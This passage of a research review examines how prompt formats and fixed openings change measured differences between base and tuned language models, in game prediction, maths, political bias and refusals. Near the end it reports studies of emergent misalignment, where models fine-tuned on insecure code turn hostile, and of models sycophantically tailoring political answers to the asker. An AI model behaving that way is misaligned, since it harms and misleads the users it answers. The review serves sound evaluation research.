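A win count doesn't measure how much better the base models did. In bargaining, base Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 and its tuned version −0.36, so the tuned model's predictions tended to be the wrong way round. Base Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B beat its tuned version by only 0.44 to 0.40, but each result counts as one win. If a shared format had shrunk every base model's lead from 0.30 to 0.02, the win count would not have changed. Conversely, if many pairs were close, a small change in the correlations could change the ratio a lot. The published ratios therefore can't show how large the training effect in a shared format is relative to the native-format gap.

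The paper does report differences in correlation for native formats. In bargaining, the base models' median lead grew from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the repeated matrix games, it grew only from 0.04 to 0.11, though 94 of the 235 comparisons come from these games. The same figures for the two shared formats would answer most of the question.

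Without any filter, the count is 380 to 100, or 3.8 to 1, so the exclusions change the headline ratio but not the direction of the result. The reported significance ($p < 10^{-40}$) assumes that every comparison is independent, but many of the models are closely related and some appear twice. The tuned Code Llama 7B, for example, is paired once with the general base model and once with a version specialized in Python.

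### The wordings that dropped out

Shapira and colleagues also tried 14 versions of the prompt. In some they asked the model to predict what a person would do, in some they described the player as selfish or inexperienced, and in some they changed the ending. Ten versions produced enough usable pairs, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. These tests all used native formats, so they show that the result holds when the wording changes, but not whether the chat template affects it.

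The other four versions failed. Three replaced the opened JSON field with "The decision is:", "Answer: " or "I", and the fourth left out the history of the game. With the endings "Answer: " and "I", the share of probability on the answer tokens fell from about 90% to below 10%. The researchers attribute this to the base models needing a structured ending to produce a valid decision.

Dropping these versions is reasonable, since a correlation based on a few percent of a model's probability means little. But it limits the claim "robust across prompt formulations" to prompts that end in a cue strong enough to make a base model answer. The same base models might give no usable predictions when prompted with an ordinary question.

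Tuned models had a similar problem in the persuasion game. With its chat template, tuned Gemma 2 9B put only 1% of its probability on the answer tokens, and several other tuned Gemma models put even less there. Only 36 of the 120 pairs passed the filters for that game.

### Where the advantage reverses

The tuned models did better in simpler settings. Shapira and colleagues tested 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two options, covering about 93,000 human decisions. Tuned models won 57 to 14 and were ahead in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent.

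According to the researchers, tuning makes a model predict how people ought to act, which works when people do act that way. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theory prediction, in which neither player would gain by switching strategy alone. Tuned models' predictions were closer to this equilibrium than base models' were (0.41 against 0.28). Base models did better over many rounds, where people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges.

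The reversal is also evidence about the prompt. If the chat template simply made tuned models worse at predicting people, it should have done so in one-shot games too. But the published figures for those games are inconsistent. In the paper's list of results for each pair, no model has a correlation above 0.16 on the one-shot games, so the filter of 0.3 should have removed every pair, but 71 remained. Either the filter was different for these games or the list contains an error. The lottery results don't have this problem, because many of their correlations are above 0.5.

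Comparing rounds within the longer games is the best test of the explanation, because the rules and players stay the same. In the first round, tuned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining. They also led in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), although leads this small could be chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

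The history of the game makes the difference, but it also lengthens the prompt, and a chat template may matter more around a long exchange of offers and messages. A tuned model might treat that exchange as a conversation in which it should be agreeable. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, which is evidence that the template is not the whole explanation. Shapira and colleagues already have predictions for all four combinations of model and format, so comparing them round by round would show how much of the reversal depends on the template.

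## How much of the gain from post-training can a better opening recover?

Researchers usually report the gain from post-training as the post-trained model's score minus the base model's score. Any points the base model loses because of an unsuitable prompt are therefore counted as gains from post-training. In Shapira and colleagues' games, the base models gave few usable answers unless the prompt included an opened JSON field, and base models have a similar problem on maths tests.

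Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results*, tested six base models on five maths benchmarks and one logic benchmark. One prompt called the model an expert and told it to reason step by step, as prompts for tuned models often do. Another only labelled the text "Problem:" and "Solution:". The researchers tried both with and without solved examples. These are the average scores for four of the models:

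| Base model | Instruction | Instruction and examples | Labels | Labels and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |

With the instruction alone, the large Llama model scored barely higher than the small one. If a tuned version of the small model scored 50, its gain over the untuned version would be 45 points with the first prompt and 13 with the last.

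Examples alone added 7.6 points to the small Llama model's score and labels alone added 11.3, but together they added 32.4. Part of the reason may be that the program can stop the output at the label "Problem:", before the model writes another question. Without that stop, a scorer that takes the last number in the output can pick up the wrong answer.

### Two tokens

A good opening can do as much as a full set of examples. Wang and colleagues, who made a model change topic by editing its training data, also measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning they could recover by fixing the first one or two tokens of a base model's response. They split each response to a prompt $x$ into an opening $c$ and a continuation $y$:

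$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

A model's accuracy depends on how often it uses each opening and how it continues from there. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one opening leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and all others 20% of the time. A model that uses the good opening in 30% of its responses scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20, or 38%. If training raises that 30% to 90%, the score rises to 74%, even though the model continues each opening exactly as before.

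To find good openings, the researchers first listed the 20 that a model was most likely to produce on 100 training problems. For each one, they sampled 16 continuations on each of 30 problems and measured how much the final answers agreed, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a) \log_2 \hat p(a),$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of continuations that gave answer $a$. If all 16 agree, $H$ is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 1. The search picks the opening with the lowest average entropy and never uses the correct answers. A model could agree with itself on wrong answers, but for Olmo-3-7B the chosen opening scored within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 alternatives.

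That opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". The full stop is there because the prompt's last sentence lacks one, so the base model often begins by finishing the sentence. For Qwen3-14B the search chose "Alright,". On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results for five models were:

| Model | Base | Base with fixed opening | After reinforcement learning | Share of gain recovered |
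|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 99% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 72% |

The last column divides the rise from the opening by the rise from training. This ratio is lower on some harder tests. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, the opening raised Olmo-3-7B's score from 12.0% to 23.3%, about half the gain from training, which raised it to 35.2%. But for Qwen3-14B, the opening did slightly better than training on the same contest (30.0% against 26.6%).

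The trained models in this table had reinforcement learning on maths but no instruction tuning. The released Instruct and Think versions of Olmo-3-7B, which had full post-training, scored higher on MATH-500, reaching 92.1% and 96.5% with their chat template. The fixed opening recovers about 72% and 66% of their respective gains over the base model. Each model was tested in its native prompt format, so some of the remaining gap may come from the prompts.

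In 16 attempts without a fixed opening, the base Olmo-3-7B model found the right answer at least once for 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 97.6% after reinforcement learning. Training mainly raised the chance that any one attempt would be correct.

### Where the trained model differs

If the first tokens matter this much, reinforcement learning might work largely by making good openings more common. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the probability of Olmo-3-7B's opening from 14% to 65% and that of Qwen3-14B's from 4% to 58%. They also found that the base and trained models' next-token probabilities after identical text differed most at the first two tokens and fairly little after that.

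A better test lets one model write the opening and the other continue. The researchers did this with Olmo-3-7B, switching models two tokens after the first blank line:

| | Base model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model opens | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained model opens | 77.7% | 75.1% |

The interaction in this crossed design is small. Changing the opening shifts the score by 31 to 36 points, while changing the model that continues shifts it by between −3 and 2. One weakness is that a base model that writes only "Answer: 1002" has finished before any switch, so the trained model can't improve that response. This may keep the 43.7% low. It doesn't affect the bottom row, where the base model wrote everything after the opening and still matched the trained model.

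In another test, the researchers changed a single weight matrix in the base model's last layer so that it would produce the opening by itself about 95% of the time. This raised accuracy nearly as much as supplying the opening had.

How much reinforcement learning appears to help also depends on the prompt. With the prompt used in its training, the trained Olmo-3-32B beat its base version by 20 points. With a different prompt that asks for a boxed answer, it led by 8 points (54.3% to 46.0%). When both models were also given a fixed opening, the trained model scored 92.4% and the base model 91.5%. The trained model had learned to begin well after its training prompt, but this carried over only partly to the other prompt.

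### A blank line or a single newline

The study began with a correlation. In 2,000 responses from Olmo-3-7B with no fixed opening, those that began with a blank line were right far more often than those that began with a single newline. The researchers then supplied each kind of break themselves:

| First break | Share of responses | Accuracy when the model chose it | Accuracy when the researchers supplied it |
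|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 29% | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| Single newline | 56% | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 15% | 45.6% | |

Easy problems might lead the model both to start with a blank line and to answer correctly, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the blank line helps. But among the 340 problems where the model only sometimes started with a blank line, responses that did were still right 47 points more often, so differences between problems can't be the whole explanation. The last column shows that the blank line itself helps, because there the researchers chose the break for every problem. If easy problems had inflated the 71.6%, accuracy should have dropped when every problem got the blank line, but it rose.

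The type of break matters mainly because of the words that follow it. A blank line is usually followed by "Okay", and a single newline is often followed by "Answer" or "Problem". Responses that continued with "Answer" usually gave an answer with no working, and 14% were right. Those that continued with "Problem" could start a new exercise or restate the old one, and 1% were right. The researchers' program stopped generation at a new "Problem:" block, so it may have cut off some of these responses before they reached a solution.

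When the researchers supplied a newline followed by "Okay", accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 74.9% for "Okay" alone. A newline therefore does little harm if a good word follows it. Without the supplied opening, the model would almost never have produced "Okay" as its first token, since it ranked 542nd on average.

### Is it only the extra length?

The fixed opening also made Olmo-3-7B's responses longer, from about 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700. More tokens give a model more room to work, so length could explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues made three checks:

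- Some openings led to responses about twice as long as those after "Okay", yet accuracy was lower than with no fixed opening.
- Ten random openings all made responses longer, but accuracy ranged only from 27% to 47%.
- When the researchers cut every response at the same number of tokens, the "Okay" responses were ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

Extra length alone therefore does not explain the gain. It may still be necessary, because a five-token reply has no room for intermediate steps.

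More attempts could make up for a bad opening. Taking the most common answer from nine ordinary responses was as accurate as a single response with the fixed opening, but used 6.7 times as many tokens.

### Turning "Chicken" into a reasoning cue

The prefill "Okay" reached 77.9% on MATH-500, although it contains no advice about mathematics. An automated search for a better prefill, which had access to the correct answers, settled on "Let's analyze the problem carefully." and reached only 67.0%. The search was run only once, but the result suggests that a cue's effect doesn't come from its meaning.

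Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. Late in pretraining, in a stage called mid-training, Olmo-3-7B's developers had included synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models. About 83% of these traces began with "Okay". The researchers went back to the model as it was before mid-training and trained three copies on 10 billion tokens each, in the same order. One copy got the original text. For another, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. The last had the same replacement plus the edit described earlier, which put "Okay," in place of the label "Question:". MATH-500 accuracy, with each word placed after a blank line, was:

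| Opening word | Original text | "Okay" replaced by "Chicken" | "Okay," also put in place of "Question:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

After training on the original text, the model continued "Chicken" with a made-up problem about chicken nuggets. After training on the text with the replacement, it continued with ", so I need to factor the expression" and then a correct solution. The scores are low because this training was short. When the researchers made the same replacement in the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training text, the score with "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with 18.2% without the replacement.

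This is strong evidence that an opening works because of the text that followed it in training. The association can also be harmful. Tying "Okay," to questions caused the change of topic described earlier and cut accuracy to 0.2%.

How often a word opened a reasoning trace does not explain all the results. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 149,000 traces but worked almost as well as "Okay". "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from mid-training. It had already improved accuracy before that stage, so the model must have learned part of the association from ordinary pretraining text. The edits also raised accuracy with no fixed opening, for reasons the study does not establish, but that increase of 10 to 13 points is too small to explain a rise from 2.4% to 37.2%.

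The text before a cue also matters. In a similar experiment on SmolLM3-3B, after the researchers had tied "Okay" to questions, it scored 2.4% following a blank line but still scored 25.0% following the marker that opens a block of reasoning, where it had appeared in the traces.

Prompt instructions can acquire their effect in the same way. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training text, then told the model to "Think duck duck goose". Accuracy was 16.5%, up from 6.4% without the edit and about the same as with "Think step by step" (14.9%). An instruction prefix that seems clear to a person may therefore work for a base model only if similar wording came before the right kind of text in training.

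### Models that need a different cue, or none

A cue that works for one model can fail on another. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.5%, and the program could find no answer in 94% of its responses. The best opening the researchers tried raised the score to 2.0%. Four solved examples raised it to 18.7%, but adding an opening after them lowered it. Olmo-3-7B did slightly worse with the examples (38.8%) than with the prompt alone, so examples aren't always the best baseline.

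A cue chosen on maths problems may not suit other tasks. "Alright," lowered Qwen3-14B's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 86.3% to 82.6%. For SmolLM3-3B, the search chose "The", which raised the coding score from 17.2% to 21.8%, although "Okay" raised it to 45.8%.

A cue was chosen separately for each base model but not for the trained models. This may have favored the base models, though adding the cue to the trained Olmo-3-7B, with the prompt from its training, raised its MATH-500 score only from 75.0% to 75.3%. A more serious limit is that both models in the data experiments had synthetic reasoning traces in their training text, so their base versions had already learned to write worked solutions. An opening may help a base model much less if it was trained without such traces.

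Qwen2.5-Math-7B is at the other extreme. It scored 63.3% with no fixed opening, and none of the openings added more than 3 points. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had already found that this model answers questions best with no template at all. They tested two sizes of it on five maths benchmarks. The average scores were:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
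|---|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. It made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer a question instead of continuing it, but the Qwen models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a bare question already resembles the start of text these models were trained on, and adding a template only makes it less familiar.

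Liu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the smaller model with each of three prompts. With a suitable set of training questions, every version ended at about 40%, so the apparent gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's template and 7 with the question alone. Most of the 32 points therefore came from repairing the damage done by the R1 template. They conclude that researchers should be more cautious about claiming huge gains from reinforcement learning.

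### Which baseline?

Such training has often started from the Qwen2.5 models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) warns that these may not represent base models in general, because pretraining on large amounts of synthetic data has already taught them to follow instructions. It therefore also reports results from training Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave each base model the same prompt as its trained counterpart for a fair comparison, but that prompt was often the one used in the counterpart's training. In one coding test, the shared prompt ended with an opened code fence, which should help a base model at least as much as a trained one.

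*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) acknowledges that accuracy depends heavily on the template, and it used a Qwen chat template for several base models. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did much better without a template in Liu and colleagues' tests, so its base score in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* may be too low.

Changing how tokens are chosen can also improve the baseline. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) keeps the base model's weights fixed and favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability. On three benchmarks of maths, coding and science, single responses sampled this way were about as accurate as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

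A better opening doesn't seem to recover the full gain on the hardest problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that sharpening a base model's distribution did not consistently recover the gain on AIME. In its comparison of Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning, the trained model usually began with "Alright" and used only 3.2 different openings in 16 responses, compared with 15.6 for the base model. But it also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3. In one example, the base model overlooked an overlap between two families of solutions, but found the right answer when the researchers replaced a few of its tokens with the trained model's choices. A fixed opening recovered only half of Olmo-3-7B's gain on AIME 2024, possibly because it can't add a check in the middle of a solution.

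A baseline can also be too strong. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured the gain from letting a model write out its reasoning over having it answer directly. Models asked for a direct answer often reason anyway, which shrinks the measured gain. The most accurate model tested did so in four out of five maths answers. An evaluator can prevent this reasoning by starting the reply for the model. Switching between the two baselines, with and without this prevention, reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs, so a poor baseline can change the ranking of models as well as the size of the gain.

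### Right answers in the wrong format

Accuracy is only one of the things that post-training changes, and a better prompt may recover it without recovering the rest. The Gemma 2 9B test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, mentioned earlier, is an example. It gave the base model 50 questions from each of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base, no examples | Base, three examples | Tuned | Share of gap closed |
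|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 50% | 76% | 86.5% | 71% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 16% | 70% | 74.8% | 92% |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 8% | 36% | 57.9% | 56% |

With only 50 questions, each base score could be off by 10 points or more, but most of these rises are too large to be chance. On MMLU, tuning appears to add 59 points when the prompt has no examples, but a better prompt recovers 54 of them.

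Examples barely changed the format of the base model's reasoning. It wrote numbered steps only on BBH, and rarely there. The study's method was to alter one of these steps and let the model continue from there, so responses that reasoned in ordinary prose could not be used, even when they reached the right answer.

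## Does the prefix change findings about opinions and safety?

If a prefix shifts a model's answers politically to the right, the resulting score still looks plausible because questions about politics have no correct answers to check against. On maths problems, which do have correct answers, a prompt that doesn't suit the model usually produces a low score. Safety scores are also hard to interpret, because a low rate of harmful output can come from a model that avoids harm or from a prompt that the model didn't treat as a request.

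### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, measured the political leanings of 11 models, four base and seven tuned. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Each statement came in three versions: the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expresses the opposite political view. They tested each version with nine prefixes, such as "Decide on the truthfulness of this statement.", and with no prefix. They collected three answers from each model for each combination, 88,110 in total.

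A classifier labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated to the statement. For the statements that belong to one political side $d$, let $A$, $D$ and $N$ be the numbers of answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral. Then

$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}, \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}.$$

The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its partial scores are 0.4 for the left and −0.2 for the right, so its overall bias is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and 0 overall, so a tendency to agree isn't mistaken for an ideology. However, a score of 0 can come from moderate answers, constant agreement, random choice, or strong views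 that cancel out.

Changing the prefix can reverse a base model's measured political leaning. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left with the prefix "Give your opinion on the provided statement." It leaned strongly right, further than with any other prefix, when given "Please respond to the provided statement." The chat version leaned left with that second prefix. A researcher who used only the second prefix would therefore report that tuning moved the model from right to left, even though the base model already leaned left with the first.

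Neither prefix has political content. The two prefixes may suggest different kinds of document to a base model, such as an opinion column or a debating exercise, but the study did not test this.

In all three open model families, the tuned versions were to the left of their base versions, both on average and when the researchers looked at the prefixes separately. Their other conclusion, that base models are "relatively unbiased", is weaker. The average for Llama 2 7B is near zero partly because it combines some prefixes that produced a left lean and others that produced a right lean.

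The classifier's exclusions add to the doubt. Faulborn and colleagues dropped every answer that the classifier labelled with a confidence below 0.9, about 33% of the data. The remaining labels were accurate (an F1 score of 0.93 on answers labelled by hand, where 1 is perfect). But base models lost more answers than tuned models, either to this threshold or because the answers were unrelated to the statement, so the estimates for base models are much less certain. If a prefix makes a base model drift off topic, those answers don't count towards the score, so the scores for two prefixes may rest on different statements.

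All nine prefixes are also instructions, which suit tuned models better. Faulborn and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the best way to measure bias in base models. The models are old, too. The base models are from the Llama 2, Falcon and first Mistral families, and the commercial ones are GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4.

### A change of verb

The study builds on *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, in which Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed that tuned models' answers also depend on the wording. They gave ten tuned models the Political Compass Test with its four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but didn't tell the models to choose one. Even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. In a sample of these failures, the model stressed that it couldn't hold an opinion in 95% of cases and gave arguments for both sides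 in 63%.

Most earlier studies had used prompts that told the model to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues did the same, but also varied the question slightly. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 on a scale from −10 to 10. The largest distance between the results for two wordings was greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Both models in this part of the study stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording, so the wording changed only how strongly they leaned. For the base Llama 2 7B, it also changed the direction of the lean.

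The answer format had a larger effect on individual questions. When the models wrote a blog post or an opinion piece instead of picking an option, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition.

### Are base models neutral?

No later study appears to repeat the ten-prefix design on current base models, but several have tested parts of it. The closest is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), since revised to cover OLMo 3. They took 239 statements from European voting quizzes, combined six versions of each with 12 instructions to make 72 prompts per statement, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt.

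The OLMo 3 7B base model leaned the same way as its post-trained versions across eight policy areas, for example towards a larger welfare state and against restrictive migration policy. Its leanings were weaker, and in two areas its score was not significantly different from zero. The base model Falcon 2 11B was similar. Unlike these two, Pythia 12B slightly favored restrictive migration policy, but many of its answers were invalid.

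A base model may appear to have only a weak lean because the prompt fails to keep its outputs on topic. Outputs that ignore the prompt pull the score towards zero, much as they dilute the Leak-Rate in Gonen and colleagues' study. A base model with the same lean as its tuned version would then look more neutral, even though tuning had only taught the model to respond to the question. Ceron and colleagues similarly attribute the weak results of base models to their difficulty following instructions, even in prompts written for them to continue.

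A model can score near the centre of a political test because it has no consistent position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ran the Political Compass Test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, and its individual answers leaned left on about 50% of the economic questions, as expected by chance. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was 71%.

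The training data also make a leftward lean in base models plausible. Ceron and colleagues estimate that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in its instruction data. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often shifted a model's score significantly whatever the content of the fine-tuning data, so any further leftward shift in tuned models might not come from the political content of the instruction data. It also found that the size of the shift depended substantially on the question's wording.

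A base model's outputs can also be politically centrist on average when the individual outputs are not. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 sentence openings. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". After "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it wrote in the conservative think tank's own voice. Each opening is evidence about who is writing, and the base model continues as that writer. The average therefore depends on the mix of openings as much as on the model.

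The tuned version gave balanced overviews. It called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and set out arguments for and against. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from quizzes that force a choice and don't allow this kind of answer. But some of the balance may come from the tuned model replying to the openings instead of continuing them. After "Medicare for All would", it began a new sentence with "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". Prefilling its reply with the unfinished sentence would show whether it stays balanced when it has to complete the claim.

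### Are tuned models more stable?

Faulborn and colleagues found that tuned models, except GPT-3.5, varied less across prefixes than base models did. Newer models support this only in part. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, showed models posts by politicians and asked about each post in five ways, for example whether the model agreed with it or supported it. The possible answers were support, oppose, neutral and not sure. The table shows how consistent the answers were across the five wordings:

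| Model | Version | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without neutral and unsure answers | Share of neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 56.9% | 70.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | 61.7% | 73.9% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 60.8% | 67.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Tuned | 49.5% | 68.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 56.5% | 63.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Tuned | 54.2% | 70.3% | 16.2% |

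Tuning made Llama more consistent but Gemma much less consistent. Most of Gemma's drop disappears when neutral and unsure answers are excluded, so the tuned model was mainly switching between taking a side and declining to take one. In all three families, the clearest change with tuning is a rise in neutral answers. These answers pull the score towards zero in Faulborn and colleagues' formula, so a prefix that discourages them can make a tuned model look more partisan without changing which side it takes.

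Ten neutral-sounding prefixes can also all leave the same feature unchanged, such as who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) began survey questions with a sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. They tested six tuned models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 questions that divide US parties. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions without the sentence, and on 14–43% with it. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat produced a smaller change, raising the figure to 85–93%.

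When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the asker wanted, without giving the asker's identity, the models picked the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. They conclude that the models usually lean left partly because they adapt their answers to an imagined academic asker. A model's report about the asker may not reflect what drives its answer, but the effect of the added sentence doesn't depend on such reports. Faulborn and colleagues' prefixes are polite, informal or emotional, but never state the asker's beliefs, so the average across them can't show how the models respond to conservative users.

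The conclusion also depends on the type of question. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), multiple-choice and written answers to matched questions fell on the same side of the political scale in only 70.6% of cases. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) reproduced the left lean on a Swiss policy questionnaire, then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. The questionnaire results did not predict the votes. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates.

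### Do base models refuse?

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without tuning. Given 100 harmful requests each, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused about 3% of harmless requests.

Each base model had a different prompt format. The Qwen base model worked with its chat template. The Gemma base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense with the official template, so its prompts used a modified template with the labels "user:" and "assistant:". The LLaMA base model's prompts used similar labels in plain text, but left out the chat version's introduction about a helpful and polite assistant.

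All three formats present the next text as an assistant's reply. The 48% is therefore the rate at which base models continue an assistant's transcript with a refusal, and the rate could be quite different if the same request appeared as a forum post. The scoring also favoured the chat models, because it identified refusals by stock openings such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" and would miss a base model's blunt refusal in other words.

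Recent base models may be imitating tuned models whose chat transcripts appeared in their training data. This could well apply to Qwen and Gemma. It is a weaker explanation for LLaMA 1, which refused about half of the requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were also shorter and blunter than those of its chat version. Whatever causes base models to refuse, a study that assumed they never do would attribute all 90 points to tuning, when the two kinds of model differ by only 42 points in these formats.

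Other researchers avoid the assistant format and test whether a base model completes an unsafe text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that an ordinary base model completed 44% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 11% for a model pretrained for safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports 9.9% for its ordinary base model, and 2.9% and 1.0% for two versions that learned to reflect on safety during pretraining. Both studies show that pretraining can make a base model safer. The rates for the two ordinary base models differ more than fourfold, but the studies used different models and different prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to either.

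These rates also can't be compared directly with refusal rates, because a base model can avoid producing harmful content without refusing, for example by continuing an unsafe text with a warning, a change of subject or gibberish. The opening tokens of a response can also shift a model between refusal and compliance, and Tam cites research in which safety training changed only the first few tokens of the output.

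### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues, who first described it in 2025, also found it in a base model, where the rate they measured depended on whether the questions were formatted like the fine-tuning data.

One would expect this if a base model uses format to identify the kind of document it is continuing. A base model fine-tuned on code may associate the bad behaviour with code files and continue ordinary questions as it did before fine-tuning. Testing it only on ordinary questions could then miss most of the effect, and testing it only on code-like questions could exaggerate how far the effect spreads.

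The format of prompts in the training data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the prompts in three fine-tuning datasets (bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and insecure code) without changing their content. Emergent misalignment became weaker in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. Two studies with equally harmful training data could therefore report very different rates of misalignment because one presented the data as requests for advice and the other as code.

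The choice of baseline matters too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives harmlessness scores for three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on two questions:

| Question | Pretrained | Tuned | Tuned, then trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your wish? | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| I feel bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |

On the question about a wish, the model trained on insecure code scores 22 points below the tuned model and 12 below the pretrained one. The tuned model is the right baseline for the effect of the insecure code, because training on that code started from it. But the pretrained model also scores below the tuned one, so some of the 22 points may be a partial return to how the model behaved before tuning. Two questions aren't enough to settle this, and the pretrained model's answers to the first varied widely.

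A low score also doesn't necessarily mean harmful intent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests can fail to separate misalignment from a loss of ability, and that measured misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds. Mistaking lost ability for misalignment is a greater risk with base models, whose answers are often strange before any harmful training. Domingues and colleagues instead compare eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in each model before and after fine-tuning. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

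### One prefix, an average and the worst case

An auditor who tests a model with one prefix learns how it behaves with that prefix, which is sometimes enough. If a company's product always puts the same instruction before a user's text, a test with that exact instruction is more informative than an average over ten others. But a test with one prefix gives little information about the model in general, and Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting tested.

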